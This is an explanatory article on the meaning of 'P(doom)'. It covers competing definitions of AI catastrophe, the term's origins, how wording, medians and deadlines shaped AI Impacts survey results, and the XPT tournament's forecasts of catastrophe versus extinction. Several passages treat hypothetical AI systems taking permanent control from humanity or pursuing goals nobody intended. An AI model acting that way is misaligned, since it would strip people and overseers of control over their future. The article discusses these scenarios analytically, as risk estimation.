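# What "doom" means in estimates of AI catastrophe

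## What is a probability of AI doom a probability of?

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence leads to a disastrous outcome for humanity. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(X) means the probability of an event X. Researchers, executives and commentators give their P(doom) as a single percentage, and journalists collect these percentages in lists. "Doom" has no agreed definition. Some people mean the death of every human, others also count a future in which everyone lives but people no longer decide anything important, and many give a number without choosing a definition.

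Two estimates from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, show why it matters which outcome a probability refers to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted both in a list of estimates. Going by the percentages alone, a reader would take Amodei to be the more worried of the two, although only Hubinger's figure is specifically for human extinction.

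Hubinger named an event and a date: every human dead by about 2036. Amodei named neither. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer asked for his P(doom), which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered with a broader phrase of his own, that things go "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the phrase to cover threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks, though that is TechRadar's reading, not Amodei's. So Amodei might put extinction by 2036 at 1% or at 20%, and Hubinger might put things going "really, really badly" at 15% or at 80%. One person could hold both published figures without contradiction.

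Even colleagues who agree with each other can describe different events. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Samuel Marks, in the same exchange as Hubinger, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The phrase in brackets covers futures that Hubinger's sentence excludes, without specifying which ones count as similarly bad.

### Origin and spread of the term

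The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), citing the Doomsday Clock and the even odds of doom that the astronomer Martin Rees had given in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler, a sceptic, suspected that predictions of doom sell. He was not writing about AI. For some years the term remained what Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls an inside joke in rationalist spaces, and during that time its meaning narrowed to disasters caused by AI.

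The term P(doom) reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 30 May, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement gave no probability, but Eisikovits (2023), in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, described executives and safety researchers who had spent the past few months offering predictions under the name P(doom). By December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining the term as tech slang.

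Writers have never agreed on which outcome P(doom) refers to. Eisikovits wrote of a "large-scale catastrophe", which could leave most people alive, and Business Insider India wrote of AI destroying humanity. Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, chose "species-wide catastrophe". The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines P(doom) most narrowly, as the strength of a person's belief that a superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades. On that definition, a forecaster who expects a terrorist to use AI to kill half of humanity has no reason to raise their P(doom).

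### The outcomes people have in mind

Extinction, the easiest outcome to define, means that no humans are left, though some forecasting questions use a proxy, such as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future, whether AI systems seize it or people gradually hand it over.

Existential catastrophe is a philosophers' term that covers both. Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and listed three forms of it: extinction, a collapse of civilization without recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Both philosophers measure the loss against what the future could have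 held, not against how people live now. Suppose that AI systems take over the reachable galaxies and leave humans the Solar System, in comfort, for good. Humanity has then lost nearly everything it might have had, which is an existential catastrophe on a fairly literal reading of Bostrom. (One could reply that AI systems are Earth-originating intelligence too, and that the potential survives in them if they do something worthwhile with the galaxies.) Yet many people would call this future good, and one of them could state a P(doom) of 20% while thinking an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense 90% likely.

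A global catastrophe is mass death on a stated scale, from which recovery is possible. Forecasting questions most often set the threshold at more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, also uses a threshold of about 10% of the world's population, but it counts people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment could qualify. One of its historical examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million of the world's about 1.8 billion people. That is roughly 3% to 6%, which is below a threshold of 10% dead.

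"Extremely bad outcomes" is vaguer than any of these. The phrase comes from surveys of AI researchers, which give human extinction as an example and leave each respondent to decide how bad an outcome short of extinction must be to count.

Global catastrophe, disempowerment and extinction do not fit on a single scale of severity, because two things vary separately: how many people die, and whether the loss is permanent. AI systems could take control permanently without killing anyone, and might even make people richer. A pathogen designed with an AI system's help could kill a billion people and leave survivors who rebuild within a few generations. Neither event includes the other, and which of them is worse is a moral question that no definition can answer.

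Loss of control and mass death can occur together. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens, as Axios reported. He treats the deaths as possible rather than expected, and as the deaths of most people rather than everyone. Grey and Segerie also describe futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, possibly in artificial minds, which some people would consider worse than extinction.

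### One forecaster, four answers

Imagine a forecaster who has thought about all of this and divides the future into five outcomes that do not overlap.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% |
| Disempowerment, with human survivors | 9% |
| Some other permanent loss of humanity's potential | 13% |
| Mass death, then recovery | 5% |
| None of these | 70% |

If an interviewer asks for this forecaster's P(doom), the answer depends on what doom means. It is 3% if doom means extinction, 12% (3 + 9) if it also includes disempowerment, 25% if it means existential catastrophe, which adds another 13 points, and 30% if it means any of the disasters in the table. All four answers accurately report the same beliefs, though the largest is ten times the smallest.

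The interviewer now asks how likely it is that more than 10% of humanity dies. This question is more exact, but the table can't answer it, because a forecast about permanence can't be converted into a forecast about deaths. Extinction and mass death with recovery add up to 8%. Some of the disempowerment scenarios and other permanent losses may also involve mass death, so the answer could be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

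### What else a bare percentage leaves out

A stated figure can leave unclear not only the outcome but also the time window, the period within which the event must occur to count. Hubinger gave a decade, while Amodei's sentence contains no date. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists death within 5 to 10 years and death within 80 to 200 years among the many things that people call p(doom).

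An estimate may also be conditional on another event. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers. He objected, among other things, that some questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Suppose the forecaster in the table gives such machines a 60% chance of arriving and thinks that none of the four disasters can happen without them. To estimate the risks assuming the machines do arrive, the forecaster would divide each figure by 0.6, so 3% becomes 5%, 12% becomes 20%, 25% becomes about 42% and 30% becomes 50%. The same beliefs can therefore produce honest answers from 3% to 50%, depending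 on which disaster the question covers and whether it assumes the machines arrive.

A probability of AI doom also depends on which causes the forecaster counts. Grey and Segerie distinguish misuse, where people use AI to do harm; misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended; and systemic risks, which build up as societies come to depend on AI and which no single actor causes. If a terrorist group designs a plague with a chatbot's help, one forecaster will count the deaths as AI doom and another will attribute them to terrorism.

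Forecasters also differ in the human response they assume. A business-as-usual estimate supposes that nobody makes a special effort to prevent the disaster. An all-things-considered estimate includes the efforts the forecaster expects, so someone who sees a grave danger but trusts governments to act in time can give a high business-as-usual estimate and a low all-things-considered one. Finally, the format of the answer varies. Forecasters may type a percentage into an empty box, give odds such as 1 in 5,000, choose among ranges, or use a word like "unlikely". Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 5,000 can say so in odds, but may well round it to 0% or 1% when asked for a percentage.

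### Probability without a record

P(doom) is a degree of belief. It expresses how strongly a person expects doom, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). Cosmos Institute contrasts it with a figure from the London merchant John Graunt, who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check Graunt's sums, but according to Cosmos Institute no such records exist for human extinction, so P(doom) has to be a different kind of probability.

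People usually define such a probability through betting. If a person regards 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, their degree of belief in rain is 10%. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that this doesn't work for an apocalypse. Nobody would be alive to collect, so even a person certain of extinction should pay nothing for the ticket. A comparison with chance devices avoids this problem. A person whose degree of belief in extinction is 10% considers it exactly as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls.

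Some critics think people should not state such numbers at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert's estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Hinton, who has himself given 10% to 20%, concedes much of this. He told CNN that people who state such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark repeated in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This is a strong objection to taking the number on authority, but the number can still mean something, since a gut feeling can be as strong as the expectation of drawing a red ball. Vagueness about the event is a bigger problem than the lack of a track record. If nobody could say afterwards whether "doom" had happened, the listener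 cannot tell what the speaker expects, even if the 10% is sincere.

Degrees of belief also have to fit together. The rule that matters most here is containment: a narrower event can never be more probable than a broader event that contains it. Let A be extinction and B existential catastrophe. Every future with A in it also has B in it, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A),

and since the last term cannot be negative, P(B) is at least as large as P(A). By the same reasoning, extinction by 2036 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100. People break this rule fairly often, because a detailed story can feel more likely than a bare outline; psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

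The rule applies only to estimates made by one person at one time and under one condition. The forecaster in the example above gives a 42% chance of a permanent loss if high-level machine intelligence arrives, and a 30% chance of any disaster at all without that assumption. The two estimates are consistent, even though the permanent loss is the narrower event, because they are made under different conditions. The rule also does not apply to comparisons between disempowerment and mass death, because neither contains the other.

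### Medians and means

Surveys add another step, which is combining hundreds of answers into one figure. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. For P(doom), the two differ greatly because most people give low figures and a minority give very high ones.

If ten respondents answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.4%. If the last person's answer rises from 60% to 99%, the mean rises to 18.3% and the median stays at 5%. The median better describes a typical respondent's view, while the mean is the probability an outsider would assign if they had no idea which respondent to trust and weighted them all equally.

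The ten answers are invented, but the two results come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One of its questions, on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, produced a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% an "average", which most readers will take for the mean, and applied it to extinction alone. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* also left disempowerment out of its headline, and reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance. A median of 5% implies only that at least half of the respondents said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less. In the invented group, only two of the ten people chose 5%.

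If every respondent obeys the containment rule, the rule also holds for the group's median and mean. So when a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one in a survey, either different people answered the two questions or some respondents broke the rule. For outcomes that do not overlap, the mean probabilities add up to the mean probability that any of them happens, but medians generally do not add up this way. Suppose three researchers each see a 30% chance of disaster, one from misuse alone, one from loss of control alone and one from war alone. The median for each cause is 0%, although all three put the total at 30%.

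## What happened when AI researchers were asked about the risk in different words?

The question with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4% was one of four about catastrophe in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. All four describe roughly the same disaster, but they differ in whether they mention a cause, a deadline or a condition. AI Impacts assigned three of them to researchers at random, so the results are close to an experiment on wording. Differences between those groups' answers come from either the wording or chance.

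### Who took part, and what they read

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts reports the latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026). In 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives response rates of 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023.

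The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

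With response rates this low, people who already feared AI may have been more likely to answer. Grace (2023) explained in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the 2022 invitation described the topic very broadly, without mentioning AI risk, and that most people were offered money ($50 in the final round). In 2023, only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people strongly worried about AI are unlikely to have dominated the sample, though it could still lean slightly in either direction.

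Every respondent received what can be called the long-run question. It tells them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The best is "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since "extremely bad" might include many things milder than extinction, AI Impacts added more explicit questions in 2022, and one more in 2023:

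- The general question asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The loss-of-control question asks about the same outcome, but caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question, new in 2023, repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

Each respondent in 2023 received only one of these three questions. About half got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others. The general wording has since become fairly standard, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used it to question 241 language models.

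| Question | Year | n | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run ("extremely bad") | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| Long-run ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Long-run ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
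| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| General, loss of control and 100-year, pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

(A dash marks a missing figure. The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2022 and 2023 figures mostly from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from press accounts by Portfolio and by the Czech site SMARTmania.)

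No row of the table gives a probability of extinction alone, because AI Impacts has never asked for one. Grace and colleagues nevertheless report the three explicit questions under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and journalists went further. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". Like Semafor's headline, this omits disempowerment. It also attaches the 5% to loss of control, although the question about loss of control had a median of 10%. AI Impacts was more careful in its own summary, which used the phrase "human extinction or similar".

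The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is open to interpretation too. It could mean only a loss of power about as bad as everyone dying, or any future in which AI systems permanently run things, even a comfortable one. Nobody knows how many respondents read it each way. But by the containment rule, a consistent respondent's probability of extinction can't exceed the answer they gave, so the survey medians are only upper limits on the median estimate of extinction.

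### A narrower event with a higher median

The loss-of-control question describes a narrower event than the general question. If humans fail to control advanced AI and die out as a result, AI advances have caused human extinction, but people could also use AI they fully control to kill everyone. The loss-of-control question should therefore get a probability no higher than the general question's. Yet in 2023 its median answer was 10%, against 5% for the general question. The narrower question also had the higher median in 2022.

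Nobody answered both questions, so the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent. The people who got the loss-of-control question may have been slightly more worried to begin with. Random assignment makes large differences of this kind unlikely in groups of 1,321 and 661, but it doesn't prevent small ones.

The two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. In 2023, 47% of those asked the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked the loss-of-control question. A four-point gap can double the median because people answer in round numbers. Suppose 53 of 100 researchers say 5% or less, many of them exactly 5%, and the other 47 say 10% or more. The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. If four of the researchers who said 5% had said 10% instead, only 49 answers would be below 10%. The two middle answers would then both be 10%,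 and the median would have doubled even though 96 of the 100 answers stayed the same.

If the wording had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of at least four points between groups of this size about one time in ten, so the gap isn't strong evidence that the wording mattered. The repetition in 2022 adds less than it seems to, because the groups then had only about 150 people each. When close to half of the researchers would answer 10% or more to either question, each group's median is almost equally likely to be 5% or 10%, and the observed combination comes up about a quarter of the time.

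The wording may still have had a real effect despite the noise. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to work out for themselves how AI could end humanity, and someone who can't think of a way will give a low number. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes one. If that raised the estimates, it would be another case of the conjunction fallacy.

The question's grammar may also explain the higher answer. A hurried reader can take the inability to control AI as given and estimate how likely it would then be to cause extinction. This conditional probability can properly be higher than the answer to the general question. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations from each other or from chance. An experiment that asked people afterwards how they had understood the question would help more than a larger sample.

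Adding a deadline, by contrast, lowered the estimates, as the containment rule requires. With the deadline, 41% of respondents answered 10% or more, against 47% without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. The mean was also lower, at 14.4% against 16.2%. The evidence for an effect is stronger for the deadline than for naming a cause, but the medians suggest the opposite, because the median was 5% with or without the deadline and doubled when the question named a cause.

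### What the medians hide over time

Rounding distorts comparisons between years in the same way. The median answer to the long-run question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though other measures of opinion changed. Grace found that the share of researchers who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

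The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but researchers became only somewhat more worried. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three explicit questions combined, about 47% of respondents answered 10% or more in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. That shift is too large to attribute to chance, though it could partly reflect a change in who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

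The pooled result combines answers to different questions. Some respondents were thinking about any AI-caused disaster at any date, others about loss of control, and others about the next century. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported the mean of 18%, the median of 10% and all 1,489 answers as the result of one question about extinction or lasting, severe weakening of humanity. The error matters little here because the pooled mean is so close to the mean for the general question.

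Results can differ between surveys even when the wording is the same. In 2019, in a survey outside the ESPAI series, Zhang and colleagues put the long-run question to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, compared with 5% in the ESPAI rounds before and after it. The answer options and conferences were the same, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the people who replied, the other questions in the survey, or the mood of that year.

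### Extinction as one box among five

In 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes on the long-run question was 9%, while the mean for the general question was 16.2%. This is the largest effect of wording in the series, but it gets the least attention. The respondents here were the same people, since everyone who was asked the general question was also asked the long-run question.

On a natural reading, the long-run question should have had the higher mean, but it had the lower one. It covers at least as much, since extinction and similarly severe disempowerment surely count as extremely bad, and other outcomes may too. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI will exist when answering it, which ought to raise the probability.

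Some researchers may not have reasoned like this because they consider some permanent losses of human control "on balance bad" rather than extremely bad. Others may have been thinking of a disaster caused by AI well short of HLMI, which only the general question covers. The layout of the questions probably matters too. On the long-run question, any probability a respondent gives to extinction has to be taken from four other outcomes, two of them good. The general question has a single blank, so a person with only a vague sense of danger can write 20% without noticing that this leaves 80% for everything else.

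Grace and colleagues describe the answers to all these questions as mostly consistent, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or something like it. The medians, nearly all 5%, fit that description, but the means fit it poorly because the few researchers with very high estimates, who barely affect a median, seem to answer quite differently when asked only about extinction.

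### When will machines do everything?

The surveys contain an even larger discrepancy, on a question unrelated to doom. Some respondents estimated when HLMI, the ability to do every task, will be feasible. Others estimated when full automation of labour will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

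According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2098, a gap of 56 years. In the 2023 survey the years were 2047 and 2116, and the gap was more than sixty years in each earlier round.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know why answers to the two questions differ, but they list several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The automation question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs first may make the automation of all occupations seem further off.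 Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, though the question tells them to consider only whether automation is feasible.

Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant, whereas naming a cause may have made catastrophe seem more likely. Concrete detail can raise or lower people's estimates, depending on whether it reminds them of a way for the event to happen or of an obstacle to it.

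The form of the answer also affected forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. Half of the respondents named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within stated numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, the first group expected HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years.

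If a researcher in 2023 expected fully capable machines in 2047, the 100-year question left 76 years for those machines to cause a disaster, compared with seven years if the researcher expected them in 2116. If the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" can move a researcher from one date to the other, then their estimate of catastrophe may depend on which of the two they have in mind, although the 100-year question mentions neither.

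### Does the question create the worry?

Scientific American reported a more basic criticism: asking researchers for the probability of extinction by itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The article connected this with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Critics of the movement say its preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

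On the long-run question, where extinction was an example inside one of five boxes, the researchers' average was 9%. When extinction was the subject of the question, the average was 16.2%. This difference gives the critics some support, but it doesn't show that the higher figure is inflated. Putting extinction on one line out of five might equally lead people to understate how likely they think it is.

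Respondents express less concern in surveys that don't ask about extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, of whom 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up and only 2% were extremely pessimistic. Portfolio mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. But neither result contradicts ESPAI. A person can give extinction a 10% chance, be optimistic about the other 90%, and worry mainly about something more immediate. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

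The survey also asked about present harms. Grace and colleagues listed eleven worrying scenarios, and the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures were 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening inequality. The respondents weren't credulous, since more than half said that people's concerns about AI risk are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The criticism about drawing attention away from present harms applies better to the news coverage, which reduced a long survey to one number about extinction.

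Each explicit question about extinction went to only some of the respondents, so one could object that the results rest on a fraction of the sample. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied in October 2025, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. She reported that the 2023 median was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. She added that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least 5% over all time, and concluded that the median researcher puts at least 5% on extinction or something similar, however the question is worded.

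This is a good answer to the complaint about sample size, and "at least 5%" is a claim that the medians can bear. It is a weaker answer to Scientific American, because all four questions put extinction in front of the respondent. Agreement among them can't show what researchers would have said if nobody had brought it up. (Then again, it is hard to see how anyone could measure a probability of extinction without mentioning extinction.)

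### Different people, similar words

All of these effects are modest compared with the disagreement among the researchers. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The largest difference that wording made to a mean was between 9% and 16.2%, which is less than a factor of two.

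The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found the same spread when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts using a tighter definition. It asked about the risk of AI causing, before 2050, either human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it.

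In the ESPAI data, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, whereas seniority made little difference. Estimates were also high among people who work on the problem for a living. In February 2026, the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed its attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

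The nearest ESPAI wording is the 100-year question, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% in 2023. The summit question covers a period about 25 years shorter, which should lower the answers. But its outcome includes any permanent disempowerment, not only a "similarly severe" one, and its published heading doesn't mention AI, so some respondents may have added nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Opinions may also have changed between 2023 and 2026. Still, the gap between the two medians is twenty points, and no change of wording within ESPAI moved the median by more than five.

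Selection could explain much of why the numbers are higher. People who think the risk is large are more likely to make a career of reducing it and to be invited to such a meeting. But people who spend their careers on the risk also know the arguments better than a computer-vision researcher who has ten minutes for a survey. Either could raise the numbers, and it's impossible to tell from the answers alone how much each contributes.

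## How far apart are forecasts of mass death and forecasts of extinction?

AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so readers can't tell how much of the stated risk is a risk of extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is more useful here because its organisers asked the same people about both mass death and extinction, and set a numerical threshold for each.

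### The tournament and its two outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so she probably swapped the two totals.

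Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them, and wrote team summaries of their arguments. The Institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. For the long-range questions, the Institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters and scored higher the closer they came. This rewards people for understanding others' opinions rather than for being right about AI. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who score well this way also make better short-range forecasts, but it's unclear whether that extends to forecasts many decades ahead.

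The Institute defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. It defined extinction as AI causing humanity to die out or reducing the world's population below 5,000. With about 8 billion people alive in 2022, a catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths, while extinction leaves fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would count only as a catastrophe.

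Even the threshold for mass death is high by historical standards. Scott Alexander estimates on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, so it's unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

These are the median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
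|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is 3%, a quarter of their 12% forecast for catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 0.38%, a little under a fifth of their 2.13% for catastrophe. The two groups also differ more about extinction, where the experts' median is about 8 times the superforecasters', than about catastrophe, where it is 5.6 times.

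The choice of outcome therefore matters about as much as the choice of forecaster. The experts' median for catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', which is in turn 5.6 times the superforecasters' median for extinction. If a journalist reported the experts' 3% median for extinction and the superforecasters' 2% median for catastrophe simply as "the risk from AI", readers would wrongly conclude that the two groups nearly agree.

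The gap between the two forecasts is proportionally wider at earlier dates. Superforecasters' probability of extinction is 1% of their probability of catastrophe by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. Perhaps they expected an early disaster to involve people misusing fairly limited AI, and thought that only much more capable systems could kill nearly everyone. But the 2030 ratio depends on a forecast of one in a million, and answers at that scale can change greatly depending on whether people give percentages or odds.

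### What the ratios can't show

Almost any way of reducing humanity below 5,000 people would kill more than 10% within some five-year period. So if a forecaster gives 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, that person thinks about one catastrophe in four would end in extinction. Group medians can't be read this way, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual ratios.

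Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction probabilities of 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.4%, respectively. The first thinks nine in ten catastrophes would end in extinction, the second one in twenty, and the third one in twenty-five. The median probabilities are 2% for catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction, which seem to imply a ratio of one in five, though none of the three believes this. To find the typical view, one would have to calculate each forecaster's ratio and then take the median.

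The ratio also depends on which forecasters are counted. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, the median for catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82%, close to that of all superforecasters. Their median for extinction was only 0.088%, less than a quarter of the full group's. Their extinction median was therefore about 5% of their catastrophe median, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. For AI experts in the top fifth, the ratio was 8%, compared with 25% for all AI experts, but there were only five in the top fifth.

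These participants may have understood the subject better, in which case their wider gap would deserve more weight. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members may know each other's opinions.

The makeup of the expert group is another reason not to treat its ratio as the whole field's view. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruists may well picture an AI disaster differently from other specialists.

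### AI compared with other dangers

The gap between mass death and extinction was much larger for most other dangers the superforecasters considered. Their medians by 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Causes not due to humans | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

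(The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament. Each is the sum of a median for natural pathogens and a median for engineered ones, so they are rougher than the rest.)

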